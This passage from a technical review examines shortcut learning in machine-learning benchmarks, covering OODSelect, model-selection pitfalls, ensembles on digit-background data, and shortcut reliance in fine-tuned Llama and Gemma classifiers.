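At q = 0.92, the shortcut has become less reliable but is still more reliable than the core feature, so both accuracies rise with u. At q = 0.5, greater use of the shortcut lowers test accuracy by as much as 40 points. Greater use lowers test accuracy only if q is below 0.90. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition, that the shortcut's correlation with the label must be reversed or become sufficiently weak at test.

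Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these include many datasets in DomainBed and WILDS. The article contrasts them with chest X-rays in which a model detects a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it, and so would miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The researchers recommend benchmarks without accuracy on the line and warn against averaging across datasets.

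But accuracy on the line doesn't prove that a dataset is free of harmful shortcuts. Models also differ in how well they detect the core feature, and better detection raises accuracy both in and out of distribution, which can hide the damage from a shortcut. The pattern can therefore depend on which models are compared. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases on Camelyon and on four of five other datasets where models with higher accuracy in distribution did worse out of distribution, although an earlier large study had found none.

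The test examples can hide the damage in the same way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between several hundred and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted test data for groups of examples on which better models do worse. For a given group size S, their method, OODSelect, solves

minimise over groups of S test examples: the correlation, across models, between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on the group.

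They chose the examples using one set of models and measured the correlation on others. The table shows the largest groups they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Change at test | Share of test data in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | New hospital system | 77% |
| CivilComments | Other identities mentioned | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | New hospital | 41% |
| VLCS | Another photograph collection | 30% |
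| Camelyon, hospital 4 | New hospital | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | New camera location | 25% |
| PACS | Sketches | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test data but −0.60 on the group, so the overall figure hid a reversal on most of the patients. In Terra Incognita, the examples outside the group tended to show animals centred and in daylight, as in the training data. The group contained more partly hidden animals and infrared pictures.

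OODSelect searches for a negative correlation, so it might find one by chance or by collecting difficult examples. Two comparisons count against these explanations, since random groups kept the strong positive correlation and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. Still, OODSelect doesn't identify the cue responsible. The negative correlation could also arise if a new hospital labeled borderline X-rays differently, because models that had learned the old convention best would then do worse.

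The small share for PACS suggests that better models rarely do worse on sketches, so PACS is a poor test of remedies for shortcuts. For chest X-rays and CivilComments, the overall average could hide both harmful shortcuts and any benefit from removing them.

### Choosing settings without knowing the shortcut

To choose a model by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, someone must identify the shortcut and label its value in each example. So a method that trains without group labels still depends on knowing the shortcut if it uses those labels to choose its settings.

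On Waterbirds, the best group DRO model in Sagawa and colleagues' original experiments was about 30 points ahead of ERM in worst-group accuracy. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods equally by worst-group accuracy, the gap was less than two points. The studies also differed in other training details, but giving both methods the same information for tuning probably explains much of the change. On CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, equal tuning still left group DRO 7 to 11 points ahead.

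Choosing models by average accuracy can mean rejecting a remedy that improves worst-group accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points but average accuracy fell by about four.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class is surprisingly effective and needs no group labels, but this criterion can't detect every shortcut. In held-out data with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the birds in each class right, so the criterion chooses it over a classifier that is 93% accurate in all four groups. The criterion probably works better when the conflicting examples belong mostly to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA, or when the held-out data contain more conflicting examples than the training data.

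Even with group labels, choosing settings can be hard because the smallest group may have very few held-out examples. If researchers set aside a fifth of the Waterbirds training pictures, the held-out set would contain only about 11 waterbirds on land. For a model with a true accuracy of 75% on that group, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the best score among 20 or 50 settings could depend heavily on luck.

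*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretraining may also give a model information about the test data. It recommends self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, and testing each model on several domains. Waterbirds has a related problem. Izmailov and colleagues found that a large pretrained network already had the features it needed before seeing the dataset.

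### Separating the shortcut from other changes

A gain over tuned ERM means different things depending on what changed between training and testing.

| Test | What changes | What a gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Coloured MNIST without flipped labels | Mainly how the shortcut relates to the label | The model relies less on a shortcut it didn't need |
| Coloured MNIST with flipped labels | How the shortcut relates to the label, while the core feature is imperfect | The model gives up a cue that helped in training |
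| Camelyon, satellite images, Terra Incognita | The hospital, year or place, and whatever goes with it | The model copes better with some part of the change |
| PACS | The style of the pictures | The model recognises objects across styles |

Generative classifiers did better than ERM on Camelyon, but this is weak evidence for gradient starvation, because a model of the whole slide might also be more robust to a new hospital's staining. A gain on Waterbirds is more direct evidence about shortcuts, but it still doesn't identify the cause. For example, spectral decoupling helps on Waterbirds, which both the gradient starvation and uniform-margin accounts predict.

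An experiment in Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), shows how mixing two changes can mislead. Hidayat placed handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of N backgrounds, so that the background predicted the label perfectly in training. One test used the same backgrounds with different digits, and the other used backgrounds the network had never seen.

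Averaging the predictions of eight separately trained networks raised accuracy at N = 4 from 37.5% to 42.1% when familiar backgrounds pointed to the wrong digit, and from 45.7% to 67.6% when the backgrounds were new. Most of the larger gain probably comes from errors on unfamiliar backgrounds, which differ between networks and so partly cancel. Averaging can't remove the mistake that networks share when they have all learned the same wrong association, so the test with new backgrounds would probably overstate how well averaging remedies shortcuts if it were used alone.

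At N = 8, averaging raised accuracy on the first test from 71.3% to 88.4%. The averaged prediction also followed the shortcut less, as the share of predictions that matched the background's digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%.

Hidayat used squared error for these results and also compared it with log loss. At N = 8, a single network trained with log loss scored 33.1 points lower on misleading backgrounds. At N = 64, where the shortcut was harder to learn, log loss scored 2.7 points higher. The N = 8 result is some evidence that log loss itself can increase reliance on a shortcut. But Hidayat used a fixed training recipe with an unusually high learning rate of 1.0, so tuning each loss separately might shrink the difference. No training example had a misleading background either, so the experiment doesn't test whether log loss keeps a network relying on a shortcut after it has trained on exceptions.

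*SpurAudio* (2026) tests how much models rely on background sound when they classify recordings. A model receives one or five labelled recordings of each class and has to classify new ones. Accuracy was lower with changed backgrounds than on the ordinary test. It was lower still on the hardest test, where the background of a new recording matches labelled recordings of other classes as often as possible. Because the benchmark varies how often the background suggests the wrong class, it measures reliance on the shortcut more directly than a single score from a new domain does.

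### Shortcuts in fine-tuned language models

Pretraining on large amounts of text doesn't prevent a language model from learning a shortcut during fine-tuning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B as classifiers. Both models have about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

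Two of the shortcuts were artificial additions to SST-2, the dataset of positive and negative sentences. In one, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third, word overlap in MultiNLI, occurs naturally.

The table shows accuracy when 99% of the training examples contained the shortcut. The gap is accuracy on test data where the shortcut always works, minus accuracy on test data where it is absent or uninformative.

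| Shortcut | Llama, without shortcut | Llama, gap | Gemma, without shortcut | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 49.0 | 51 | 60.2 | 39 |
| Speaker label | about 70 | 30 | 84.2 | 15 |
| Word overlap | 81.1 | 15 | 82.3 | 11 |

Without added capitals, Llama reached 93.2% and Gemma 91.8%, so both could do the task. Smaller shares of capitalised text also did harm. At a 90% share, the gap was already 14.4 points for Llama and 17.4 for Gemma.

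Singh attributes the difference between the two artificial shortcuts to their position inside the network. Linear probes for the label and for the shortcut pointed in more similar directions for capital letters than for speaker labels. A simpler difference is that sentences in the standard SST-2 dataset are already in lower case, so an unaltered negative sentence looks positive to a model that goes by capitals, while a sentence with no speaker label doesn't point to either answer. A model that goes by capitals would call every sentence positive and score about 50%, close to Llama's 49.0%.

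The number of training examples seems to matter as well as the share of exceptions. The table's SST-2 results come from 2,000 training examples, of which about 20 had no shortcut. In a separate comparison of remedies, which used 10,000 examples and again had the shortcut in 99% of them, Llama's accuracy without capitals was 69.6% instead of 49.0%, while Gemma's rose only from 60.2% to 61.2%. Llama's gain fits the explanation that more exceptions are harder to memorise, though the larger dataset also gave the model more training steps.

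Just Train Twice changed accuracy by only −1.7 to +1.5 points for capitals and word overlap. For Llama with capitals, the first model got only 7 of the 10,000 training examples wrong, so there were almost no examples to emphasise when training the second model.

Singh's remedy penalizes alignment between the label and shortcut directions. It raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in both models for both capitals and word overlap, but had almost no effect for speaker labels. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce four gains identical to a tenth of a point, so the remedy needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. The gaps under ordinary fine-tuning don't depend on that result.
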